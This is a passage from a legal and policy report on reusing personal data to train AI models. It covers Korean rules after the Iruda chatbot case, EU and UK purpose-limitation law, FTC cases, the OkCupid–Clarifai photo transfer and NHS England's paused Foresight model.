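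Lee reported in July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal. The appeal court could still accept one of the defences, so the 2025 ruling does not settle how Korean courts will treat AI training as research.

Chambers describes two other decisions from 2025, both by South Korea's Supreme Court, that point in different directions. In one, a daycare director watched security footage to see whether teachers were using their phones, then told others what it showed. The court held that extracting information from personal data and using the result counts as using the data, even if nobody passes on the original. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning would make it hard for a developer to argue that learning patterns from messages is not using them. In the other, mobile phone subscribers tried to stop their carriers from pseudonymising their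 data for research and statistics. The court ruled that their right to suspend processing does not cover pseudonymisation. A Korean company that pseudonymises data properly, which Scatter Lab did not, can therefore go ahead over a customer's objection.

### Korean rules since Iruda

The commission has since explained when a company can train on its users' data without asking again. Bang (2026) published *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*, a column by the lawyer Hwang Hye-jin about the commission's 2026 guidance on privacy policies. Hwang writes that AI training on personal data does not always require consent.

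In the commission's example, a company uses conversations with its AI service to improve that service's answers. The company may be able to treat this as reasonably related to the original purpose. It must consider how closely the two uses are connected, whether users could foresee the training, whether it would unfairly harm them, and what safeguards it has. Hwang suggests telling users about the training inside the service, letting them refuse, and filtering out details such as phone and account numbers. If the training continues over time, the company must publish in its privacy policy the criteria it applied.

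This fits the Iruda decision well. Someone who types a question into a chatbot can see that the company might use it to improve the chatbot. Using the question to build a new product needs a different legal justification, which until now has mostly meant fresh consent or pseudonymising the data for research.

A third route opens on 9 March 2027, when an amendment promulgated on 8 September 2026 takes effect. The amendment will allow companies to develop AI with data in its original form, without consent and beyond the purpose of collection, if the commission approves. According to the law firm BKL, companies had complained that pseudonymisation makes data much less useful for training and sometimes makes development impracticable. Min notes in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that the bill passed the National Assembly's committees with support from both main parties.

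To qualify, a company must show that it could not reasonably build or improve the system with anonymised or pseudonymised data. It must have safeguards that meet a standard set by decree. It must aim to provide a public or social benefit or to protect the interests of the contributors or others, and the risk of unfairly harming people must be markedly low. The commission can attach conditions to its approval and, if the data is sensitive, can require a risk assessment before approving.

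Iruda would probably have failed this test. The exemption covers only data that the company collected lawfully, which rules out at least the children's messages, and a chatbot that repeated intimate conversations could hardly count as low risk. But the amendment lets the commission's judgment take the place of users' expectations. In 2021 the commission asked what users could have expected from the wording they saw. Under the exemption, it can allow a use that no contributor could have foreseen if it considers that use safe and worthwhile.

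### How specific must a purpose be in Europe?

European regulators also judge a stated purpose by what people can learn from it. In its 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party asked for enough detail to show which kinds of processing a purpose does and does not include. "New service development" fails this test because it is hard to think of a service it would exclude. The opinion interpreted the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the requirement of "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes".

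The regulators expected more detail from some companies than from others. A local shop with a short list of customers can explain its purpose briefly, whereas a retailer that analyses shoppers' habits across Europe has to say much more. The regulators also warned against using one broad purpose to cover activities only remotely connected with it. If a company's stated purpose does not match its conduct, they would look at the facts and at people's reasonable expectations to establish the real one.

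Companies that build general-purpose models, such as large language models, say that this approach does not suit them. Industry lobbyists make this case in *GDPR & AI*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register. A general-purpose model has a wide and changing range of uses, many of which its developer cannot foresee during training because the people who later use the model decide what to do with it. The lobbyists therefore want regulators to accept building such a model as a sufficient purpose in itself, provided that the developer adopts suitable safeguards. They would place most of those safeguards, such as output filters and user controls, in the finished applications. They warn that a narrower reading could keep useful products out of Europe.

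Nobody who trained a language model in 2022 could have listed everything people would do with it, but a developer can still say why it wants the data. The lobbyists explain in their own paper that a model needs to learn from names and biographical facts so that it can write accurately about historical and current events. A developer could put that explanation in a notice.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board acknowledged in an opinion on AI models that developers may not yet know how a model will eventually be used. But it said that some of the context should already be clear, and that regulators should expect developers to describe the kind of model, the functions they expect it to have, and anything else they know at that stage.

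France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took a similar position in guidance from 2024. Under that guidance, it is too vague for a company to say only that it is developing generative AI. The company could instead say that it is building a language model to answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write code, even if it does not know who will use the model for which task.

In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treated building a model and building an application on top of it as different purposes. Each needs its own explanation and may call for different data. For example, a company that adapts an existing model to answer customers' questions might use its own service records, and it would have to justify that use separately from the original training. The ICO accepted that purposes early in the process may be less precise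 than those close to release. After hearing from industry, it kept its view and said that a developer with a very broad purpose would probably struggle to explain what processing that purpose covers.

Under the ICO's approach, Scatter Lab would have needed to explain two purposes: training a model on people's messages, and storing some of those messages so that a chatbot could send them to others. The second is the one most people would have refused.

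The disagreement between industry and regulators is now fairly narrow. Both accept that a developer may collect data to build a general-purpose model, but they differ over how much the developer must disclose about the model. The regulators' answer still has a weakness, because a contributor who reads a list of abilities such as translation and summarising learns what the product does, but not what could happen to her messages inside it. She may care far more about whether the model could repeat them, or whether the developer will share them with other companies. A notice that meets the CNIL's test on purpose could leave her uninformed on both points unless other parts of it cover them.

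### Terms changed after collection

Scatter Lab's policy already contained its phrase when people uploaded their chats. A company without such a phrase may be tempted to add one later and apply the new terms to data it already holds. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data to train AI, or sharing it more widely, and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

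They relied on cases that did not involve AI. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, had promised not to rent out customers' information without their explicit consent. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the change to information it had already collected. In a 2004 settlement, the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to apply such changes to old data unless customers actively consented.

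In 2023 the Commission similarly accused the genetic testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene, of changing its privacy policy without notifying people who had already sent in their DNA or asking for their consent. The 2020 change allowed it to share customers' data with more kinds of companies, including supermarket chains and supplement makers. 1Health agreed to pay $75,000 and to get express consent before sharing health data with outside companies.

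The 2024 warning is not a binding rule, and the settlements bind only the companies that signed them. They also let a company change its terms for data it collects in future, if it does so openly. European law is stricter about data already collected, because openly announcing a policy change does not excuse an incompatible use.

Public pressure sometimes works faster than either system. In March 2023 the video-call company Zoom revised its terms to give itself a broad licence to use customers' content, including for machine learning and AI. Hardly anyone noticed until August, when posts about the clause spread online. Zoom first promised not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats without their consent. Within days it ruled out using such content to train its own models or anyone else's.

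That was a good outcome for Zoom's customers, but it depended on Zoom changing a long legal document and on someone comparing the two versions. A company that writes "new service development" into its first policy may never need to amend it.

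## How does data collected for something else end up training a model?

When a company rewrites its terms, outsiders can compare the old and new versions. But OkCupid, an American dating site, gave a face recognition company its users' photos without changing its privacy policy. In England, researchers trained a model on patients' medical records under an approval for Covid-19 research, and doctors' leaders say they did not know about it. Both are cases of purpose drift, although OkCupid had almost no procedure for approving new uses of data and the health service had several.

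### OkCupid and Clarifai

Four friends founded OkCupid's operating company, Humor Rainbow, in 2001, and the dating group Match bought it in 2011. One founder stayed on as its president, and another left to run Match Group, LLC, a company in the same group. Most of what is known about the photos comes from the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in a Texas federal court. The companies settled without admitting or denying its allegations.

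All the founders had invested in Clarifai, a start-up that builds image recognition software. In September 2014 Clarifai's chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, emailed one of them asking for large sets of OkCupid photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* names the recipient as Maxwell Krohn and quotes Zeiler as saying that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Humor Rainbow gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location information about the people in them. Humor Rainbow's president and chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work in return. The two companies signed no agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos.

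OkCupid told users in its privacy policy that it would share their information only with service providers, business partners, other companies in its group, and authorities entitled to demand it, unless it first notified users and let them opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai fit none of these categories and that users had no chance to refuse. Scatter Lab, the Korean chatbot company, could at least cite a phrase in its policy. OkCupid had no similar phrase, although "business partners" is a loose category. If OkCupid and Clarifai had signed a partnership agreement in 2014, the FTC would have had a harder case, even though users would have known no more about the sharing.

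Nobody outside the companies seems to have noticed until 2019, when the New York Times reported that Clarifai had used OkCupid photos. The FTC alleges that executives at Match and Humor Rainbow prepared a statement for the newspaper disavowing any help to Clarifai, then told users who asked that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. The FTC opened an investigation after the article. In May 2022, Biometric Update reports, it asked a court to make Match hand over documents. The court agreed, and the FTC later also accused the companies of trying to obstruct its investigation.

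The case ended with a settlement on 30 March 2026, eleven and a half years after the transfer. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Humor Rainbow and its affiliate Match Group Americas may not misrepresent what personal information they collect, why they use it, whom they give it to, or how their privacy controls work. They must report on their compliance after a year and keep records of privacy complaints for the FTC to inspect. The order expires after 20 years, although the FTC calls the ban permanent. It covers only OkCupid and any dating service that replaces it, so it does not apply to Tinder or Hinge, which belong to the same group.

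The companies paid no money and do not have to tell the people in the photos what happened. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that the FTC cannot fine companies for a first offence of this type. In 2021 the Supreme Court also stopped the agency from using Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision it sued under, to recover money for consumers. The settlement therefore mostly forbids conduct that was already illegal, though the companies could now be penalized for breaking a court order.

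The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, probably because its case was about deception and only OkCupid had made promises to the users. The complaint does not mention model training, because under the FTC's theory the deception was complete once OkCupid shared the photos. The Next Web suggests instead that Clarifai was not accused because it received the photos through a request and did not initiate the transfer, but Zeiler's email started the transfer.

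Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had never shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said that the FTC should not have settled for less.

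The FTC has ordered other companies to destroy models, but its order against OkCupid required nothing of Clarifai. The only public account of what the models were, and whether they are all gone, comes from Clarifai, which has not said how long it used them. A face recognition model from the mid-2010s would probably have been obsolete long before 2026, so deleting it may have made little difference to the company. The model could still have influenced later products, for example if Clarifai's engineers used it to label new training images. Any customer who used it before it was deleted has already benefited.

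### Foresight

Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. King's College London, where researchers first developed it, says the aim is to predict outcomes such as hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses for groups of patients, so that the health service can intervene earlier. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the researchers built it on Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta. In May 2025 the researchers announced that they were training it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England.

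NHS England, the body that runs the health service, keeps the records in a Secure Data Environment, a computing platform where approved researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. Foresight's researchers trained the model inside this platform on hospital admissions, vaccinations and other records.

Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold patients' most complete records. Early in the pandemic, the government legally directed NHS England's predecessor to collect this data from practices for Covid-19 purposes. According to medConfidential (2025), a medical privacy campaign group, the dataset contains the full coded history (diagnoses, prescriptions and other entries recorded in standard codes) of every patient in England who had not registered an objection with their GP. Patients did not consent to the collection, but were assured that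 the NHS would use the data only for Covid-19 purposes.

Foresight got access through an older agreement. In 2020 the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) set up a research programme, now called COVID-IMPACT-UK, on how the pandemic affected people with other illnesses and how those illnesses affected Covid-19. One data sharing agreement with NHS England covered the whole programme and listed 16 universities as controllers. When researchers proposed a new project, HDR UK's British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre put it to its own approvals board, which took about a month on average to decide. More than a hundred projects went through this process, according to medConfidential.

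An advisory group of doctors' representatives discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. medConfidential searched the minutes of NHS England's advisers and found no mention of the model, even though the advisers had looked at the programme again in February 2024. HDR UK said that the centre's approval processes were rigorous and that members of the public had helped review the project.

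The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), which represent GPs through a joint IT committee, objected once they learned about the training. David Wrigley of the association told Pulse (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*) that they had not known GP data collected for Covid-19 research was being used this way, and that he was unsure whether the project had followed the right procedures. RCGP (2025) said it wanted to be certain that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

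NHS England agreed to a pause in early June 2025, about a month after the announcement, while its data protection officer reviewed the matter. It had also told HDR UK's researchers that they could not start new projects under the agreement, according to the minutes of its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), a panel of independent and staff advisers.

#### Was it a Covid-19 project?

HDR UK has insisted that it was. NHS England now describes Foresight as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", although medConfidential says the original publicity barely mentioned Covid-19 and that staff edited the pages after the row began. In a preprint published in August 2026, the researchers describe predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". Indirect outcomes would arguably include a heart attack in someone whose check-up the pandemic had delayed, and might include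 most illnesses since 2020.

The advisers never gave an opinion on Foresight, but they reviewed other projects from the same programme. On 12 June 2025, NHS England asked them about the last eight projects awaiting approval. According to NHS England's minutes, they supported four and declined to support the other four, although medConfidential says they rejected a majority. They turned down a study of emergency visits for dental problems because Covid-19 was not central enough to it, and a study of ambulance use in the last year of life because its purpose was too broad. They accepted a study of stroke and dementia that included better risk prediction models, but told its researchers to focus on the Covid-19 aspects.

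Foresight, a model meant to predict any new diagnosis in 57 million people, sounds more like the rejected proposals than the accepted ones, but a narrower version might have passed. NHS England's later minutes show that in October 2025 the advisers accepted the dental and ambulance studies after the researchers had rewritten them around Covid-19. HDR UK could have submitted Foresight in the same way, but according to medConfidential it never did, before or after the pause.

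#### The complaints and what became of them

The doctors' association complained to the ICO, and medConfidential sent its own submission on 6 July 2025. medConfidential argued that a 2020 approval for Covid-19 work could not cover a general-purpose AI model begun in 2023, and that the project had skipped reviews NHS England had publicly promised for GP data. The ICO corresponded with NHS England about the model, but withheld part of that correspondence when it answered an information request in September 2025 (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

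What is known about the outcome comes from medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a post by a complainant that is openly hostile to HDR UK. According to the post, HDR UK told the ICO that it had made no decisions about access to the data. The ICO concluded that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, so the complaint against HDR UK failed. The ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project, apparently relying on NHS England, which had relied on HDR UK. But medConfidential says the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules.

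medConfidential thinks the 2026 preprint undermines HDR UK's defence, because it tells people who want the data to contact an HDR UK address first. That is weak evidence, since a contact point need not decide anything. The centre's own written procedures are more awkward for HDR UK, because they give its board the power to approve or reject each project. The UK's version of the GDPR, like the EU's, identifies controllers by what they do. The agreement listed 16 universities as controllers, the regulator reportedly settled on NHS England, and HDR UK's board chose the projects. A patient who wanted to object in 2023 would have had trouble finding out where to send the letter.

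Foresight remains paused. Before the researchers lost access, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had run first tests of its predictions. The model is still inside the secure platform. The researchers had not asked to take any results out, so nobody outside the team has been able to check how well it works.

In 2026 the government issued a new direction, a legal instruction that lets NHS England reuse the pandemic GP dataset for research on people who have consented. This helps studies such as UK Biobank, whose half a million volunteers agreed when they joined to let researchers follow their health through their records. The health secretary had announced in 2025 that he wanted to make such decisions himself instead of leaving them to GPs.

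The direction is a more defensible way to change a purpose than the one HDR UK used, because ministers acted openly and it concerns people who chose to take part in a study. It would not authorise a second Foresight, because most of the 57 million never joined a study. medConfidential still says that the government "formally tore up" a promise, and it has a point, since volunteers, like everyone else, were assured that the data would be used only for Covid. Many of them joined UK Biobank well over a decade before the pandemic dataset existed, so although they agreed to share their records with a study, they may have had no view about this collection.

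### Does de-identification release data from its purpose?

Before the pause, NHS England said that because the training data was anonymised, "it is not using personal data and GDPR would therefore not apply", according to a spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz. If that is correct, GDPR's purpose limitation rule does not apply, nor do its duties to inform patients and consider their objections.

Critics reply that the data was never anonymous. NHS England removes the name, address, date of birth and NHS number and substitutes a code. The code keeps all of one patient's events together, because the model needs intact medical histories to learn from. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of the births stay in her record, and that combination of dates is almost certainly unique in the dataset. Anyone with access who knows her children's birthdays could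 find her entry and read every other diagnosis in it. Under the ICO's guidance, which medConfidential cites, such pseudonymised data is still personal data.

NHS England's position is stronger than this suggests. Under data protection law, data is personal if someone could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the secure platform is meant to make identification unlikely. Researchers work under contract, cannot take the records away, and must submit their results for checking before the results leave the platform. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a European banking agency, that whether pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could realistically work out who the people are. UK courts need not follow the ruling, but a researcher on a locked platform could reasonably argue from it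 that the records are not personal data for them.

That argument helps the researchers much more than it helps NHS England, which holds both the original and the coded records. In the same judgment, the court said that an organisation's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them when it collects the data. The ICO also considers anonymising personal data to be processing, so NHS England would have had to justify preparing the records for Foresight even if the result was anonymous.

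The government collected the GP data under directions that limited its use to Covid-19, and NHS England's advisers applied that limit to de-identified records. In June 2025 they reviewed eight projects, all using the same dataset and platform as Foresight, and declined to support four because of their purpose. Nobody suggested that de-identification made the purpose irrelevant. So even if NHS England was right about the GDPR, it still had to ask whether Foresight was Covid-19 research.

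NHS England did not apply the national opt-out because it considered the data de-identified. People who had separately told their GP not to share their records were left out of the GP data, but hospital, vaccination and registry records have no such exclusion. According to ZME Science, a person's record cannot be removed from a model once training is finished.

The finished model may also contain personal data, because language models can reproduce passages from their training material. Luc Rocher, a data privacy researcher at Oxford, called building powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and argued that such models should stay under strict NHS control. medConfidential says Foresight's researchers had no plan for showing that the model contains no patient's details. If that is right, patients' main protection is that the model stays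 on the secure platform.

### Who could have caught the drift beforehand?

At OkCupid, the people who could have refused to give Clarifai the photos had a financial interest in agreeing. The president of Humor Rainbow had invested in Clarifai and helped to move the photos. Humor Rainbow employed no lawyers and relied on Match Group, LLC, whose chief executive was another founder who had invested in Clarifai. Requiring a senior manager's approval would therefore not have stopped the transfer. A rule that someone with no stake in the recipient must approve any bulk export might have, if the engineers who ran the export had known about the rule and been willing to insist on it.

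Clarifai was better placed than anyone else outside OkCupid to notice the problem. OkCupid's privacy policy was public, and the part on sharing would have taken a few minutes to read. A developer that asks for three million dating photos by email can be expected to wonder whether the people in them have agreed. But Clarifai wanted the data and had promised OkCupid's users nothing, so it had little reason to ask. Regulators and users could not have learned of the transfer in 2014, because it involved no contract or payment and left no public record.

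Foresight was not secret in the same way. HDR UK's centre gave it a project number and a web page, and NHS England ran the computers that trained it. But reviewers examined the programme, while the change of purpose happened in one project within it. The programme's title helped to hide this, because research on how Covid-19 affects other health conditions, and how they affect Covid-19, can include work on nearly any disease, much as "new service development" could include nearly any product.

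In February 2024, the reviewers would probably have noticed an AI model trained on data from the whole country if NHS England had given them a list of the projects running under the agreement, with a sentence on what each would produce. When they examined projects one by one in June 2025, they asked whether any would use AI and advised the controllers to find out what would happen to any model after its project ended. Requiring separate review of any project meant to produce a reusable model would have delayed HDR UK by a few weeks. Doctors' representatives could have insisted on a similar condition when discussing the terms in 2020, but few people then expected a study of heart disease and Covid-19 to lead to a generative model.

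De-identification is harder to police because an organisation that decides its data is anonymous no longer has to assess the impact on patients or tell them about the new use, and those steps might correct a wrong decision. An outsider therefore has to test the decision. The ICO recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person without specialist skills, could identify someone from the data. An independent adviser could have run that test on a sample of Foresight's records before the training began, starting with the mother's three dates. NHS England's data protection officer was the obvious person to ask for it, but the officer's review started only after the doctors had complained, and medConfidential objects that the review left NHS England judging its own decisions.

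Where the data was kept affected the remedy more than any of these reviews did. NHS England could halt Foresight within weeks because both the records and the model were on its own platform. OkCupid had given its photos away without a contract, so if its managers had changed their minds in 2015, they would have had no agreement that let them demand the photos back.

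## When does the GDPR allow personal data to be reused for training?

NHS England first responded to its critics by saying that the GDPR did not apply to its records. A collector or developer that cannot make that claim has to apply the regulation's rule on new purposes. This involves answering a series of questions in order, and an early answer can make some of the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the data personal for the organisation that wants to use it? If not, the GDPR does not govern that use, though it does govern the work of anonymising the data.
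2. What purpose did the collector state? If it described the training specifically enough, training is not a new purpose.
3. Has the contributor agreed to the new use, or does an EU or national law provide for it? Either one removes the need for a compatibility test.
4. Is the new use scientific research or statistics, with suitable safeguards? The GDPR then treats it as compatible.
5. If none of this applies, is the new use compatible with the old one under the five factors in Article 6(4)?
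6. Does the organisation have a legal basis for the new use and, if the data is sensitive, an exception under Article 9? It needs these whatever the earlier answers were.

An electricity supplier can email its customers to ask for their consent, but a vendor that bought the supplier's recordings often doesn't have the customers' addresses. A specific law can also permit reuse, but only if it pursues an aim listed in Article 23, such as public health or crime prevention, and is proportionate to that aim. Article 59 of the EU's AI Act is such a provision. It lets developers reuse personal data inside a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that a public authority supervises, to build certain systems in the public interest, such as systems that detect disease. Developers must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. A company that wants to train an ordinary commercial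 model will usually find no such law and will have to rely on the compatibility test.

### The five factors applied to one phone call

The supplier told its customer that it records calls to check service quality, and it relies on legitimate interests to do this. Its engineers now want to use the recordings to train a small model that routes callers to the right team based on their first sentence. A year later, a company that builds speech recognition software and synthetic voices offers to buy the whole archive. The message the customer heard did not mention either use.

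Article 6(4) requires the supplier to consider any link between the old and new purposes. In its *Digi* ruling on the telecoms database, the EU's Court of Justice looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link. Call routing has such a link, because a caller who reaches the billing team at once gets better service, and an employee reviewing recordings for quality might well have suggested the model. The sale has almost none, because the developer needs only speech, and recordings from a bank or a hotel would serve it equally well.

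The supplier must then consider the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the customer. She had a contract with the supplier and called about a wrong bill, perhaps because she had no other practical way to get it corrected. The supplier stays within that relationship if it uses her call to improve its own phone line. But she has no relationship with the developer, and she could not have guessed that the supplier would offer a recording of her voice for sale after she disputed a bill.

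The nature of the data weighs against both uses, because callers mention illnesses, debts and family quarrels. The engineers can reduce the problem by keeping only the opening sentence of each call, which is all their model needs. Doing this for the developer would defeat the purpose of the sale, because the developer is paying for long stretches of spontaneous conversation.

The consequence of a routing model's mistake is that the customer reaches the wrong desk. A sale could lead to a leak, further resale or a synthetic voice resembling hers, and the supplier could not get the recordings back. Most callers would never notice any effect, because one voice among many thousands hardly influences a speech recogniser, but the test must also take account of the caller whose story identifies her.

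Finally, the supplier must consider safeguards. The Article 29 Working Party accepted in 2013 that good safeguards can partly make up for a change of purpose. The supplier can train the routing model on its own servers, delete the extracts afterwards and let customers object. For a sale, it could strip out names, distort the voices and forbid resale and cloning in the contract, but it would then depend on the buyer to respect these safeguards.

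The routing model is probably compatible with the original purpose, but the sale probably is not. Neither conclusion is certain, because Article 6(4) gives the factors no weights and does not limit the supplier to these five. The company that wants to sell the recordings carries out the test itself, without a regulator approving the result in advance, and must be able to defend that result if anyone asks.

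Small changes to the facts can alter the answer:

| Change | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm runs the routing software on the supplier's instructions and keeps nothing | Still compatible | The firm is a processor, and the purpose is still the supplier's |
| The same firm keeps the calls to improve software it sells to other clients | Doubtful | The firm becomes a controller with its own purpose, and the caller has no relationship with it |
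| The routing model also detects late payers and makes them wait longer | Probably incompatible | The caller now suffers a disadvantage because of what she said |
| The supplier sells short transcripts without names instead of audio | Probably still incompatible | The risk is smaller, but the link and the context are as weak as before |
| The original message named speech training and the buyer | No test needed | Training was a stated purpose, though it still needs a legal basis |

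A supplier could most easily miss the case where an outside firm keeps the call recordings and uses them to train a product for others, because nobody hands over an archive or advertises a dataset.

### Legal basis and legitimate interests

Even if the supplier's lawyers decide that training the routing model is compatible with the original purpose, the supplier still needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for it. Suppose the supplier recorded a call as proof that a customer had changed her tariff, and the recording was necessary for her contract. Training a routing model on that call may be closely related to the original purpose, but the supplier doesn't need the model to provide her with electricity. It would therefore have to rely on another ground, most likely legitimate interests.

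Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. Some lawyers take this literally and treat compatibility as sufficient. However, the Working Party had required both compatibility and a legal basis, and a recital helps to interpret a regulation but cannot override its articles. The disagreement matters little for the routing model, since legitimate interests would probably cover it anyway. The recital does not help the buyer of the archive, because the buyer did not collect the calls and has no earlier legal basis to extend.

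Opinion 28/2024 explains how a developer can rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued it in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. The Board declined to say that training always or never qualifies. A developer must pass a three-step test for each model.

The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, not speculative. The Board gave the examples of a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. The developer must then show that it needs the personal data, which it cannot do if a less intrusive method would work as well, such as training on less data or on anonymous data. Lastly, it must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. The Board stressed what those people could reasonably expect, given where the data came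 from, whether they had any relationship with the developer and whether they had made the data public. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation.

A developer that fails at the weighing stage can try again with stronger protections. The Board's suggestions include masking personal details, leaving out certain sources, waiting a while between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. An opt-out is close to useless when a developer buys recorded support calls, because it usually cannot contact the callers to tell them about it.

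In Opinion 28/2024, the Board expressly left out the compatibility of purposes and sensitive data, though it did discuss the consequences of training a model unlawfully. A developer that passes all three steps has therefore shown only that it has a legal basis. Companies that cite the opinion as general approval for training on old customer data are relying on it for a question it does not cover.

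Two months earlier, the Court of Justice had ruled on a more ordinary sale, in which the Dutch tennis association sold its members' details to sponsors, including one that offered gambling. The court accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. It also noted that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed, which makes it hard to call the undisclosed sale necessary. An electricity supplier that writes to its customers every month could also tell them and ask beforehand.

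### Data collected on consent

Consent is a firm legal basis, but it covers only the specific purpose a person agreed to. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board told controllers to ask for consent again before using the data for a new purpose, unless another legal basis better reflects the situation. Regulators dislike it when a collector asks for consent and then switches to legitimate interests because the answer has become inconvenient, since the original request then looks like a pretence.

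The wording of Article 6(4) is less strict than this, because it does not expressly forbid applying the compatibility test to data first collected on consent. A volunteer who recorded sentences for a university's study of dialects might reasonably expect the same team to reuse them in a follow-up study, but her consent to the first study would still be a poor argument for selling recordings of her voice.

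A company that asks for consent to record calls therefore has to ask again before training on them, whereas one that relied on legitimate interests may apply the five-factor test instead. This gives companies an incentive not to ask for consent, even though asking is more respectful.

### Does commercial training count as research?

Under an exception in Article 5(1)(b), further use for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller meets the conditions in Article 89(1). Those conditions require safeguards, above all collecting and using no more data than necessary. The controller must pseudonymise the data if the purpose can still be achieved that way, and must use data that no longer identifies anyone if that would be enough. The exception covers only purpose limitation, so the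 controller still needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9.

The GDPR is more permissive about reusing data for research because research on a dataset normally does not affect the individuals in it. In 2013 the Working Party used the term "functional separation" for the principle that people who use data to find general patterns should not also use it to make decisions about the individuals it describes. It said that a company that wants to analyse or predict the behaviour of particular customers would almost always need their consent.

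Whether training a commercial model qualifies depends on the meaning of "scientific research", which the GDPR's articles do not define. Under Recital 159, the term should be read broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, which supports the companies' case. Developers can also argue that they test new methods, publish some of the results and cannot separate the experiment from the product, since they often sell the same model they used for the research.

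The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took a narrower view of research in a preliminary opinion in 2020. On this view, research follows the methods and ethical standards of its field, including independent oversight, and aims to increase society's collective knowledge rather than serve mainly private interests. A developer that trains a larger version of an existing model on purchased calls, and keeps the data and method secret, would struggle to fit that description. If technological development alone counted as research, almost any software company could use the exception to reuse almost any data.

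The more persuasive approach is to look at what the company does with the data at each stage. A speech developer might train several small models on old calls to learn whether a new method reduces errors for regional accents, then publish the comparison. That is recognisably research. If the developer then puts one of those models into a paid product, the purpose has changed again, and the model's origin in an experiment does not settle whether the new use is allowed. The South Korean court that ruled on the Iruda chatbot also rejected a research defence, though South Korean law counts technology development as research more readily than the GDPR does.

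Developers can also argue that training is a statistical purpose, because a model's parameters summarise patterns in its training data. But Recital 162 describes statistical results as aggregate data, not personal data, that are not used to support decisions about a particular person. A model that can repeat a caller's words doesn't fit that description, and neither does one that its owner uses to assess individual customers.

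### The UK's changed rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the UK version's rules on reuse by adding Article 8A. The main changes took effect in February 2026. The Act keeps the five factors and adds a list of uses that automatically count as compatible. The list includes uses the person has consented to, research with the required safeguards, and specified public purposes such as responding to emergencies, detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people, but it does not mention AI training.

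British law now also defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not. The House of Lords voted to require that the research also be in the public interest, partly because some members feared that AI companies would relabel product development as research, but the House of Commons removed that condition. A commercial developer therefore has a better argument under British law than under EU law that its training counts as research, although a court could still decide that routine training cannot reasonably be described as scientific. The research must also not be likely to cause people substantial damage or distress.

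The Act is firmer than the EU text in two respects. It confirms that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful, settling for Britain a question that Recital 50 left open. It also requires a controller that collected the data on the basis of consent to ask for consent again, with limited exceptions.

A change in the UK wording may matter more to companies that buy data. The EU text bars processing data in a way incompatible with the purposes for which it was collected, without specifying who collected it. The UK version now bars a controller from processing data in a way incompatible with the purposes for which that controller collected it, "whether from the data subject or otherwise". A developer that buys support calls to train a speech model has, in this sense, collected them for that purpose, so the training matches the purpose of collection.

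The electricity supplier would still break the rule by selling the data. The developer would still need a legal basis, and would have to treat people fairly and, in most cases, inform them. But it would not have to compare its plans with the message the customer heard, so it would have one less reason to ask what that message was.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, partly to settle these disputes through legislation. Two of its changes would have directly affected the reuse of personal data for training.

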